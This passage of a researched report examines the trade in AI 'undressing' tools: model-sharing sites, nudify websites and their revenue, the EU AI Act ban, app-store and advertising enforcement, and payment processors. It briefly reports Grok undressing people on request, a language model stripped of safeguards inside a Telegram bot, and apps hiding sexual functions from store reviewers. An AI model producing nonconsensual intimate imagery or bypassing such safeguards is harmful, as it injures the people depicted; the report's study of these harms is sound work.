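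The report led to official complaints within days. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. In the United States, Senator Margaret Hassan of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) sent Hugging Face's chief executive a list of questions and asked for answers by 20 August. According to her letter, Hugging Face told the magazine WIRED that it was working on a "gap" in the use of safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools. The company also said that filtering prompts or scanning results across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

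Hugging Face could require developers of image-generating Spaces to include a filter as a condition of hosting. Building one filter for every Space would be hard, because each Space is a separate program and the company can't easily tell which part of it is a prompt or where the finished picture will appear. The few Spaces that check their results mostly use Stable Diffusion's classifier, which Hugging Face already offers in its own software library. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites go further and run such filters themselves, since a developer can remove one that comes with the model. A site can't do this for a model somebody has downloaded, but a Space runs on Hugging Face's computers, where the company can set the terms.

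### Sharing hashes of banned models

Moderators of ordinary websites can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks the rules. A model is harder to judge because it contains no pictures, and its output depends on the prompt and any other files the user has loaded. Wagner and Cetinic cite Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale (2024) among researchers who find traditional moderation inadequate for model-sharing sites. Wagner and Cetinic also point out that leaving a harmful model up multiplies the harm, because each copy can produce any number of new images.

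Sites could judge a model once and then recognise it wherever it reappears if they shared hashes of the models they remove, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Civitai already computes a hash for every file, using the standard SHA-256 method. With a list of these hashes, one reporter at 404 Media identified 5,000 banned models on Hugging Face under meaningless names. Hugging Face could have done the same and blocked further copies as they arrived.

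A shared list also requires the sites to agree on what is forbidden, and they don't agree about most sexual content. But according to Wang and colleagues, all seven sites with published rules prohibit or restrict models of real people, so if one site listed such a model, the others would at least have reason to review it.

SHA-256 matches only exact copies. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, while the pictures stay the same. The archivists seem to have left the files unchanged, perhaps because their index also identifies them by hash, but they would have a reason to alter them if sites started blocking by hash. A more robust method would compare the weights themselves. For a LoRA, this means comparing the correction BA that it adds to each of the model's matrices. Small edits to the file would hardly change BA. Neither method would detect a new LoRA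 trained on the same actress's photographs.

### Checking models before they appear

Cui and colleagues conclude from the 63% figure that sites should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication, because deleting a model comes too late once people have copied it. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making CSAM, and removing between five and ten more models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models for making realistic images of minors, and take this as a sign that active enforcement works. Wang and colleagues, who searched more sites and more kinds of model, labelled 1,105 models as placing minors in sexual contexts. Their count doesn't separate drawn characters from realistic ones, so the two findings may not conflict.

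The simplest check is to read a model's name, tags and description, which works as long as uploaders are honest. Among nearly 24,000 models, Wang and colleagues found only 66 whose names disguised a sexual or violent word, for instance by replacing letters with symbols, but their keyword search would have missed any that were well disguised. They also found four developers who had filled the descriptions of 12 models with politically sensitive Chinese phrases, so that a site with strict moderation might remove copies uploaded without permission.

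A site could also run each new LoRA with its trigger words and check the images. Face-recognition software might identify a famous actress, but it could identify Ben's colleague only if the site had a photograph of her, and few people would want sites to collect those. The site may not need to know who she is, because a LoRA that draws the same realistic face whatever the prompt was probably trained on pictures of one person, and the site could ask for proof of that person's consent. Hawkins and colleagues propose that sites require such proof from uploaders. This check would also catch LoRAs of invented people, whose makers would have no consent to show, and running every upload several times would cost money.

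Civitai's total ban avoids most of these judgements because it covers every model of a real person, whatever its purpose. It therefore removes harmless models too. Two models of Vladimir Putin, which people might well have used for satire, were among the deleted files that reappeared on Hugging Face. The ban doesn't cover general sexual fine-tunes, since these depict nobody in particular.

Acting against uploaders' accounts may achieve more than checking every file. A small number of people uploaded a large share of the celebrity models to Civitai, and the backup files on Hugging Face belonged to 424 accounts. The archive site is unlikely to join a hash-sharing scheme, but many of its links would stop working if Hugging Face closed those accounts. The archivists would presumably re-upload the files elsewhere, perhaps to the file-sharing services that 4chan users already rely on, where fewer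 people would come across them.

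## Undressing websites, chat bots and hosted generators

Ben, the invented user who wants a fake nude of a colleague, needs a website or chat bot that accepts her photograph and returns a finished picture, not the files that archivists copy between hosts. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) went through 20 undressing websites page by page in July 2024, as a new customer would. They uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to give pictures of people to these operators, so their findings cover what the sites advertise and charge, not how convincing the results are.

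### What the customer sees

Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Half let visitors browse without an account and required one only to make or buy something, and four let people start making pictures without logging in. Nine sites could also put the person in the photograph into a sexual scene chosen from a menu. By mid-2025, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*, more and more sites could turn a single photograph into a short explicit video.

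Customers usually pay with credits. Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the research company Graphika, found operators selling them as "gems" and "desires". Eight of the sites Gibson and colleagues studied made a first nude for free, but blurred or watermarked it so that the customer would pay for a clean copy. At the cheapest paid tier, a picture cost 31 cents on average, and prices ranged from six cents to a dollar. One site employed people to do the work with AI tools and charged $20 a picture.

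Ten of the 20 sites had terms of service that required the consent of the person in the photograph. Seven of those ten also mentioned consent where a customer would normally see it, and the other ten never mentioned it. None of the 20 checked whether the person had consented. Gibson and colleagues point out that the pornography industry already has ways to check, such as identity documents and software that compares a verified person's face with the uploaded picture.

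Age checks were little better. Six sites never asked whether the customer was an adult. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, did a larger survey (*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*, 2026) and found 163 sites accessible from Britain, where sites with pornography must verify their visitors' ages. Only two of them did, and another 61 just asked visitors to click "yes". Weak age checks matter because some of the known offenders are schoolchildren.

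Only one of the 17 sites where customers could open an account let them delete it. If Ben regrets what he has done, he may have no way to remove his colleague's photograph from the operator's servers.

### What the operator needs

An operator needs a website, a model, computers to run it on and a way to attract customers, and can buy nearly all of this from ordinary companies. Of the 181 sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey, 104 used Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects sites from attacks, and 28 used the hosting company Vercel. The registrar Namecheap had sold web addresses to 65 of the 181. The institute writes that nothing suggests these suppliers know what their customers do. A few suppliers could disrupt much of the trade, but the operators use standard software that they can quickly move to another provider.

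Many sites also let customers log in with a Google account, which saves them choosing a password and may make the site look more respectable. Gibson and colleagues found this on 12 of 20 sites in 2024. A year later, Lakatos found it on 53 of 85 (*AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*). The share was about 60% both times, so Google does not seem to have blocked many of these sites from using its login in between.

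Computing power is probably one of the main running costs, since ten of the 20 sites sold a better place in the queue and eight sold faster results. But an operator doesn't have to run a model, because five sites rented out theirs for $20 to $299 a month through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The most expensive subscription included a manager and a marketing plan. Someone with no knowledge of image models could open an undressing site this way, and closing that site would not shut down the model it used.

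Operators reward people who bring in customers. Eight of the 20 sites had affiliate programmes, and the six that published their rates paid 25% to 50% of what new customers spent. Five gave ordinary users two or three credits for each person they recruited. One large service advertises that it has paid affiliates $2.6 million, at rates of up to 40%. That would mean at least $6.5 million in sales through affiliates, but Patane could not verify the claim, and a company recruiting affiliates has a reason to exaggerate.

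Some operators run several websites, which lets them target different kinds of customer and stay in business if one address goes down. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked closely at 28 busy sites, it found at least 12 groups of web addresses that shared the same site icon, and other groups that shared a server or a contact address. The institute could identify only 14 companies behind the sites, and none was registered in just one country with transparent ownership. One of the busiest services is registered in Belize and at a residential address in England, while its terms of service specify Estonian law.

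Some operators use chat bots instead of a website. The institute found at least 36 undressing bots on the messaging service Telegram. A bot is an account run by software. The customer sends it a photograph and gets the altered picture back in the chat. Many bots take payment in Telegram's own currency.

### How much traffic and how much money

Several groups have used data from companies that measure web traffic to estimate how many people visit these sites. The earlier of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's two surveys is *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, made two counts a year apart, in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* and *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

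| Source | Period | Sites | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | May 2025 | 31 | Almost 21 million visits |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | More than 10 million visits |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 busiest of 181 | 161 million visits, or about 54 million a month |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | More than 40 million visitors a month |
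| Mantzarlis | October 2026 | 10 | More than 38 million visits |

The ten sites in the third row had about five times as many monthly visits as Indicator's ten had a few months earlier. The institute included face-swapping tools and general image editors that lack safeguards, and many of their visitors may want something harmless. Defining the category differently can therefore change the total several-fold. Indicator's own figure nearly quadrupled in a year, but part of the increase may come from a change in which ten sites it counted. The traffic is large, but the figures are too inconsistent to calculate a growth rate.

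Revenue is harder to estimate because operators don't publish accounts. Lakatos put the whole trade's revenue in the millions, in what Indicator believes to be the first such estimate. Any estimate depends heavily on the share of visitors who pay. As a rough calculation, if one in a thousand of the 40 million monthly visitors bought $10 of credits, the 181 sites would take in about $5 million a year, rising to nearly $50 million if one in a hundred did.

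### Which models the services run

Evidence that undressing services run open models is limited. Gibson and colleagues write that many of the 20 sites they studied refer to building on open-source models, but they give no number and could not check these claims. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue states that the tools typically build on Stable Diffusion or Flux, but it did not test this on the 181 sites. The most direct evidence comes from Mantzarlis, who found that at least two of ten large sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open models. The label doesn't show whether the operator downloaded the weights, uses somebody else's fine-tune or pays another company to run the model.

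Operators also have an economic reason to use open models. An operator who depended on a closed model would have to get past its refusals with every photograph, and the developer could cancel the account at any time. A downloaded model avoids both problems. Closed models can't be ruled out, though, since Grok undressed people on request for weeks. Undressing apps also existed in 2019, before Stable Diffusion was released. Open models probably generate most of the images today, but nobody has shown what share they generate, or whether operators use fine-tunes or the base models as released. Some sites resell other sites' services, so a few models could supply many websites.

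Some companies openly run other people's fine-tunes for paying customers. Wang and colleagues searched the catalogues of two commercial API providers for the 23,947 harmful-purpose models in their collection and found 3,930 listings, all but two of them from one provider. Customers don't have to download anything, and a website operator can add a hosted model to a product with a few lines of code.

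About 97% of the listings came from Civitai or the archive site that copies from it. Only 202 had been downloaded more than 10,000 times on their original site, so the larger provider seems to have imported models in bulk rather than picking out popular ones. Most were for sexualised poses or copied characters. The providers don't publish usage figures, so the listed models may have produced millions of pictures or hardly any. The listings also don't show which models undressing sites use, because Wang and colleagues left out models made only for editing photographs.

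The same study found 15 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that people had built for harmful services, five of them for sexual chat. One could run as a Telegram bot and combined a language model stripped of its safeguards with an image model for sexual pictures. Its characters included a girl described as 17. Wang and colleagues recommend that API providers, like model-sharing sites, run their own filters and screen models before offering them.

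### Lawsuits, closures and replacements

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of a group of undressing websites in 2024, and in 2025 Meta sued a company that had advertised undressing apps on its platforms. Such lawsuits can close individual services. Four of the 24 sites that Gibson and colleagues originally found were gone by their final visit, though the researchers don't say why. Lakatos reports that some services have shut down under pressure from platforms, courts and regulators, but the trade as a whole adapted.

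Closing a service also leaves some customers still looking for it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found advertisements that used the names of popular but defunct tools to attract people searching for them. In October 2025, one of the services mentioned most often in the press had more than twice its average monthly visits from the preceding winter and spring. Visits to Indicator's ten sites rose by 4% in six months. The lawsuits may have slowed that growth, but any effect on the total was too small to stand out.

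The need for new laws is debatable. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, concluded that the Netherlands already had enough legal grounds to act against online sexual violence, and noted that the responsible minister had listed many criminal provisions that could apply to providers of undressing apps. If that is right, the problem is that there are too few investigators and too few operators within their reach, and another ban will not change either. The counter-argument is that a specific ban means prosecutors don't have to fit undressing sites into an older offence, and gives hosts and payment companies a clear reason to refuse these sites as customers.

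Britain chose to create specific offences, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, gives police guidance on those that cover undressing tools. The government's crime and policing legislation also targets people who possess, make or supply image generators built to make CSAM. It could therefore apply to someone who keeps such a model on a home computer, who would not be affected by action against websites. Operators abroad will be harder to reach, but British police at least have an address for the service registered in England.

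### The European ban

The European Union put its ban into the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, where Article 5 already prohibited a short list of practices. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act did not mention undressing tools. The member states' governments and the European Parliament added the ban in the spring, after the Grok affair. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

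The new text prohibits selling, operating or using an AI system that makes realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without consent. The consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A parallel clause covers CSAM but allows authorised testing of whether a system can produce it, which Arkansas also tried to protect.

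According to the regulation's preamble, a provider that intends its system to make intimate pictures of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. If the provider intends something else but such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result, the system is lawful only with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and results, and detecting abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work, and the provider must correct failures that people report.

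This exemption protects general image editors, and it could also matter to developers of open models. They must account for foreseeable ways to get around a safeguard "without significant technical modification". Switching off a separate filter is hardly a significant modification, but fine-tuning the model may well be one. On that reading, a developer who relied on a removable filter would not comply, while one who trained the model to refuse might, even though someone else could undo the training. The preamble also takes into account how a provider releases a system, and mentions open-source releases. It is less clear whether a file of model weights alone counts as a "system". The Next Web argued during the summer that bans on apps leave the underlying models online, and whether the new law meets that objection depends on how these questions are settled.

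The ban doesn't cover partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, so it would not apply to many of the bikini pictures that people requested from Grok. It probably doesn't apply to Ben either, because the AI Act's rules for users exclude personal, non-professional use. National criminal law determines whether he has committed a crime.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act sets the limit at the lower of the two. An undressing service with sales of €5 million could therefore be fined at most €350,000, so the headline maximum is a much greater risk to a company like xAI than to a typical operator.

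### Nine of ten sites on the first day

On the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz checked the ten most visited undressing websites and could reach nine of them from both Germany and Italy. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide traffic. The researchers also gave ten sites a photorealistic picture of a woman who does not exist. None refused it because of its content, eight began to undress her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The only visible safeguards were checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent. Shultz said the ban was still "functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition" (Bot Mutiny, *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect*, 2026).

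The audit shows that the operators did not withdraw from Europe voluntarily. It can't show whether the ban will work, because nobody had yet had time to enforce it. National authorities must do most of the enforcement, and Belgium, Austria and Croatia had reportedly not appointed theirs. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quotes one national regulator as saying earlier in the year that the division of work between these authorities and the EU's AI Office was still undefined. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, as Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports. Eight of the ten sites operate from outside the EU, so authorities may have to work through hosts and other suppliers, which takes longer than sending an order to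 a local company.

The ban protects identifiable people, and the woman in the test picture does not exist, so undressing her was not in itself a violation. A site that undresses a photorealistic invented woman after one click on a checkbox would almost certainly do the same to a real one. But an operator could claim to have a check that blocks only pictures of real people, and outsiders could not disprove this without uploading a real person's photograph. Mantzarlis and Shultz propose that regulators either get full access to how the sites process pictures or set up a legal way to test the sites with photographs that volunteers have donated.

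The audit's October figures are a useful baseline. If visits from the EU fall over the coming months while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban is probably having an effect, although some Europeans will hide their location and others will move to sites outside the top ten. A repeat audit would have to track operators as well as web addresses, since an operator that loses one address may already have another.

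## App stores and advertising

Ben can also get a fake nude of his colleague from an app on his phone. Most people install phone apps from Apple's App Store or Google Play. Apple and Google both prohibit undressing apps, but researchers found dozens of them in January, April and October 2026, and each time the companies removed some.

### What the stores control and what they forbid

Apple and Google review an app before they list it. They then decide where it appears in search results, suggest search terms as people type, sell advertisements among the results and display an age rating. They also take up to 30% of what users pay inside the app, and they can remove it later.

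Google Play bans apps that "degrade or objectify people", including those that "claim to undress people or see through clothing". Apple's rules were vaguer for most of 2026. They prohibited "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "in exceptionally poor taste, or just plain creepy", according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*.

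A ban on apps that claim to undress people is easiest to enforce when the developer advertises the function. Google also requires apps that generate content with AI to block any content the store forbids. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) points out that Apple had no equivalent rule in the spring of 2026.

### Three investigations in one year

For its January investigation, the Tech Transparency Project, part of a Washington watchdog group, searched both stores for words like "undress" and also tested apps from a list compiled by the broadcaster CNBC. The researchers uploaded AI-generated photographs of women who do not exist, then asked each app to undress the woman or put her face on a nude body. They counted 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, or 64 different apps, as 38 were in both. Apple said it had removed 28 of them, though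 the researchers counted 27. Google removed 31.

The count includes apps that would only put the woman in a bikini, and some that the researchers judged by their home-screen templates because the functions cost money. It therefore overstates how many apps produced a nude picture in the tests. It probably also misses many other apps, because the researchers tested only some of those in the stores.

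In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* examined how customers find these apps. The researchers tested the first ten results for each of seven search terms. About 40% of the apps (18 of 46 in Apple's store and 20 of 49 on Google Play) could undress a woman or show her scantily clad. Apple's search suggestions led to nine more and Google's to two. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for such an app, and Apple sells those advertisements itself. Apple later removed 15 apps and Google seven.

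The third investigation, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), dates from October. The researchers set up four accounts for a 13-year-old boy, two with each company, and turned on parental controls for one account at each. They tested the first 15 results for 14 search terms and found 135 apps that could digitally undress people and were available to the boy. Parental controls made little difference because both stores base age ratings on what developers report about their own apps. A parent who has to approve a download may therefore see a rating that looks suitable. In January, one app that made a topless video of a test figure was rated 13 and over on Google Play and nine and over in Apple's store.

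The analytics company AppMagic supplied the download and revenue figures for all three investigations. The last column of the table is calculated from them.

| Investigation | Where the apps came from | Apps | Downloads | Revenue | Revenue per download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Searches and CNBC's list | 64 | 705 million | $117 million | $0.17 |
| April | First 10 results for 7 terms | 18 (Apple) and 20 (Google) | 483 million | $122 million | $0.25 |
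| October | First 15 results for 14 terms | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | $0.71 |

### Why the totals jumped

Downloads were 11 times higher in October than in April, and revenue was 32 times higher. Growth can't explain these differences, because it would mean five billion new downloads in six months, or about three for every five people on earth.

In October the researchers added general search terms such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator". By then both stores also blocked four of the most explicit terms, so a larger share of the results came from general searches. These searches return apps that many people install for ordinary photo editing, some of which will also digitally undress someone on request.

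The averages support this explanation. Apps in the January count averaged about 11 million downloads, and those in the October count averaged about 41 million. At the January average, 135 apps would have had 1.5 billion downloads, so the other 4 billion must come from much more popular apps. Most of these are probably general-purpose apps, but the published totals don't separate them from apps that people install mainly to undress someone.

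The Tech Transparency Project named one face-swap app with more than 100 million installs on Google Play in both January and April. If the April total of 483 million downloads includes this app, it accounts for at least a fifth of them. The project's researchers could not test the app in April because it had no free functions, and they cited its templates of women in bikinis and on magazine covers. When Daffalla and colleagues tried to use the app to put faces on nude bodies, it rejected three of their four pairs of pictures.

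Like the download counts on Civitai, these totals don't measure abusive use. Most of the revenue also goes to the developers. Sherman (2026) writes in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that Apple and Google made the $3.9 billion, but at a commission of up to 30%, their share would be at most about $1.2 billion, much of it from harmless use.

### Apps that never mention undressing

Daffalla and colleagues did the most systematic test of general-purpose apps. They searched both app stores for "face swap", found 420 apps, and could test 155 that let users combine any two pictures. They gave each app four pairs of AI-generated pictures. Each pair had one picture of a clothed person and one of a nude person, and the pairs covered men and women with light and dark skin.

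All four swaps worked in 109 of the apps (70%). Another 30 refused every pair, and 16 refused only some. Half of those 16 failed only on pictures of people with dark skin, so their filters seem to protect some victims less well than others. In Apple's store, 80% of the apps had no effective filter, compared with 59% on Google Play. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's rule on generative AI may explain the difference. That is plausible, but the stores also have different developers, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

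None of the 155 app descriptions mentioned undressing. Apps were no more likely to have a filter if they were popular or if their terms of service prohibited sexual content. A reviewer who reads an app's description and terms therefore learns almost nothing about whether it is safe. Daffalla and colleagues recommend that the stores regularly test a sample of AI image apps with generated nude pictures, as the researchers did in their own study. They also want legislators to protect people who run such tests in good faith.

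### More than 400 linked apps and websites

Testing an app before listing it works only if the app stays the same afterwards. In November 2026, WIRED and AI Forensics, the non-profit that had examined Hugging Face's demos in July, described a network of apps that changed after testing. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) lists pet portraits, language lessons and fitness among the apps' supposed purposes. Inside them, some customers found a tool that generated explicit pictures and videos of anyone whose photograph they uploaded. The apps loaded part of their content from the operator's servers, so the operator could show reviewers and customers different content.

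The fullest figures come from a Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*. AI Forensics traced 444 app records through the settings of connected websites. On 11 September, 27 of the apps were still on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store. The other records may belong to apps that the stores had removed or that the operator had withdrawn or never listed. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App*, reports that the investigators traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

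Apple told WIRED that the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers had changed the content later. It removed 19 apps after WIRED gave it the web addresses involved. Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it, and did not comment. Meta, which had carried the network's advertisements, said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising.

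Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, had already reported in 2024 that developers seemed to have a strategy for getting apps with hidden sexual functions past Apple. Apple tightened its rules on 16 October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October findings. The new rules ban apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and strengthen the ban on hidden functions. This gives Apple a clearer reason to remove an app, but reviewers still have to find the hidden function, and they can't do that by checking an app once.

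### Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Meta prohibits advertisements for undressing apps and promised a crackdown in June 2025. In September 2026, Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* reported that at least 5,909 of the advertisements in its sample promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. Meta could have stopped those without better detection by checking new advertisements against a list it already had.

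AI Forensics counted far more advertisements, over 84,000 since January 2026, by searching Meta's advertising library for wording and other features typical of the disguised network. The two counts used different methods, and the larger one includes every advertisement that matched, so some may be unrelated to the network. Outsiders cannot determine the true total.

Meta's business partners placed some of the advertisements. In July the Tech Transparency Project linked thousands of them to GatherOne, an official advertising partner of Meta in China. GatherOne said it was suspending new advertising accounts for undressing and face-swap services, according to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026). Meta said it takes "aggressive steps" against such apps. In September the Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual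 Abuse Imagery* (2026) reported more than 300 advertisements that contained CSAM, some of it made from photographs of real children. Most promoted AI apps from China, many of which could digitally undress people.

Estimates of how much operators depend on advertising vary widely. In January 2025, 404 Media reported that one undressing website got 90% of its traffic from Instagram ads. But the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that display advertisements brought 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest undressing websites in the winter of 2025 to 2026. Just over half the visits were direct, for instance from people who typed in the address, and a quarter came from search engines.

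Both figures can be right. A new service has no regular customers and has to advertise to get its first ones, while well-known sites, including the ten busiest, get most of their visitors without paying for them. Figures for website visits also miss people who tap an advertisement and install an app. A ban on advertising would therefore probably do more to stop new services from growing than to shrink established ones, and it might have the most effect on apps like those in the disguised network.

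### What removal achieves

When a store removes an app, new customers can't install it from there, but people who already have it can keep using it. In October the Tech Transparency Project found that apps which Apple and Google had removed still worked on its test phones. Many of these apps probably depend on a server. Among face-swap apps whose privacy policies specified where faces are processed, Daffalla and colleagues found 81 that used servers and only 17 that used the phone. A removed app that depends on a server will work until somebody switches off the server, which the store doesn't control.

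Some developers changed their apps. Three apps that had produced images of nude or topless women for the Tech Transparency Project in January no longer did so by the spring, although all three would still show the woman in a bikini. One of their developers said it had added outside moderation software. Another developer, whose dress-up app had more than 10 million downloads, released an Android update with stronger filters before the January report came out. For a general-purpose app, changing the app is probably better than removing it from the store, because people who already have it also lose the ability to make nude images with it.

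The stores can also make undressing apps harder to find. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found them easily in both stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer brought them up in June. This is the best evidence that Apple and Google can act when they choose to. The October investigation still found 135 apps, partly through general searches. If Ben searches a store for "undress", blocking the word hides the apps from him, but he can type it into a search engine and find a website.

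It is much less clear how often removed apps come back, because none of these studies followed a set of removed apps to see how many reappeared, under what names or how soon. The Tech Transparency Project's three counts each used a different search, so comparing them can't show this either. Meta says it banned the operator of the disguised network in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026), yet the network was advertising on Meta's platforms in 2026. An operator with hundreds of apps can replace one that a store removes without waiting for it to return.

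No one has measured whether removing these apps from stores reduces the number of abusive images. That would require knowing how many people used an app to undress someone before its removal, and what they did afterwards. The app operators and the stores have some of this information, but researchers don't.

### Who can make the stores act

Most of the removals followed a question from a journalist or researcher. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* describes a typical case in which Google deleted three apps after Indicator asked about them. One of the apps, which had more than 100,000 downloads, was rated for all ages even though its ads on Meta's platforms put a famous actress's face into a sexual scene.

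American law puts little pressure on the stores. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects online platforms from liability for what their users do. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint, but Daffalla and colleagues think this probably doesn't apply to a store, because it hosts the app and not the images. They also expect that laws against the software itself could face First Amendment challenges. Minnesota passed such a law in April 2026, and it may become the test case. Suing the developers is hard too, since only three of the 70 Android apps in the audit came from the United States.

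San Francisco's city attorney had already sued undressing websites. In July 2026 he sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps and gave the companies 28 days to respond, according to iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it*. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that app developers could lose their protection under Section 230 if they leave out safeguards and their marketing encourages abuse. The same argument might extend to a store that sells advertisements for such an app, but no court has taken that further step in these cases.

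### Which models the apps run

Very little is known about which models these apps use. The Tech Transparency Project and Daffalla and colleagues tested what the apps would do, which doesn't reveal what software the operator runs. The clearest case involves a closed model. In April, an iPhone app told users that xAI might process their pictures, then made a test figure topless. Its developer confirmed that it used Grok and said he had not known Grok could produce such images. In the same investigation, xAI's own Grok app refused to undress the women. The model could evidently still produce such images, and the result depended on how each app moderated requests.

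Because one of the dozens of apps used a closed model from xAI, the number of undressing apps can't be used to measure the harm from open weights. One app is too few to establish that closed models are common in the stores. xAI could have stepped in to stop this app, but if the app had used an open model on rented computers, only the store or the host could have done so.

In tests of face-swap apps by Daffalla and colleagues, the user supplied both the nude body and the face, and the app only had to combine them. Because the app did not have to generate a nude body, removing every sexual picture from a base model's training data would not have stopped any of those 109 apps. A filter on uploaded pictures could have stopped them, and 30 apps in the same stores had one that worked on all four pairs.

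## Payment processors

An undressing app in a phone store can collect payments through Apple or Google, but a website that wants to accept cards needs a payment company willing to serve it. Someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague probably has a bank card but no cryptocurrency, so a site that can't accept cards may lose that customer. Journalists and state prosecutors have pressed payment companies to drop these businesses. The best-documented result is at Civitai, which offers free model downloads and sells memberships and an on-site currency called Buzz.

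### How a card network's rules reach a website

Suppose Ben pays an undressing site $10 with a Visa card. His bank issued the card, and another bank, the acquiring bank, receives the money on the site's behalf. Visa, the card network, connects the two banks and sets the rules for both. A payment processor, such as Stripe, signs up the website and links it to the acquiring bank. In a statement about the processor Nuvei, two commissioners of the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, explain that banks approve some merchants to use the networks directly, but most have to go through a processor the banks have approved.

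The website therefore usually has no contract with Visa. But the networks require banks and processors to vet merchants and deal with misconduct as a condition of access, and the processor writes those requirements into its own terms. A processor that keeps a merchant the network objects to risks losing its access for very little money. Stripe's standard rate in 2023 was 2.9% plus 30 cents, or about 45 cents on a $5 membership. A cautious processor will refuse some legal businesses to avoid that risk.

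Visa and Mastercard also give every online purchase a code for its type. Gambling is coded 7995 and gets extra scrutiny, according to PYMNTS's *Reuters Uncovers Fake Websites Used To Process Gambling Payments*. AI image generators are harder to classify. LegitScript, a company that vets merchants for the payment industry, reports that card networks have sent notices about generators whose websites showed no sign of adult marketing. It flags such merchants as a higher risk because it often can't verify their safeguards. LegitScript has a commercial interest in these concerns, but Daffalla and colleagues found it just as hard to judge face-swap apps by their descriptions.

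### How Civitai lost its card payments

In September 2023, 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe was processing payments for Civitai and for a hosted generator that let only paying subscribers make sexual images. Stripe's published rules excluded pornography, and the company did not answer 404 Media's questions. In late January 2024, Stripe extended the rules to AI-generated pornography, but 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes* found that it was still serving both sites after the change. In August 2024, Civitai moved to another payment provider, which also accepted PayPal and Alipay (Civitai, *Paddle*, 2024).

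Pressure from payment processors became serious in January 2025, when they told Civitai to remove all NSFW content or lose the ability to take payments, according to an account Civitai published that October (Civitai, 2025). Civitai kept its NSFW content but offered smaller concessions. In April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, and stopped people from earning money with content that showed real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

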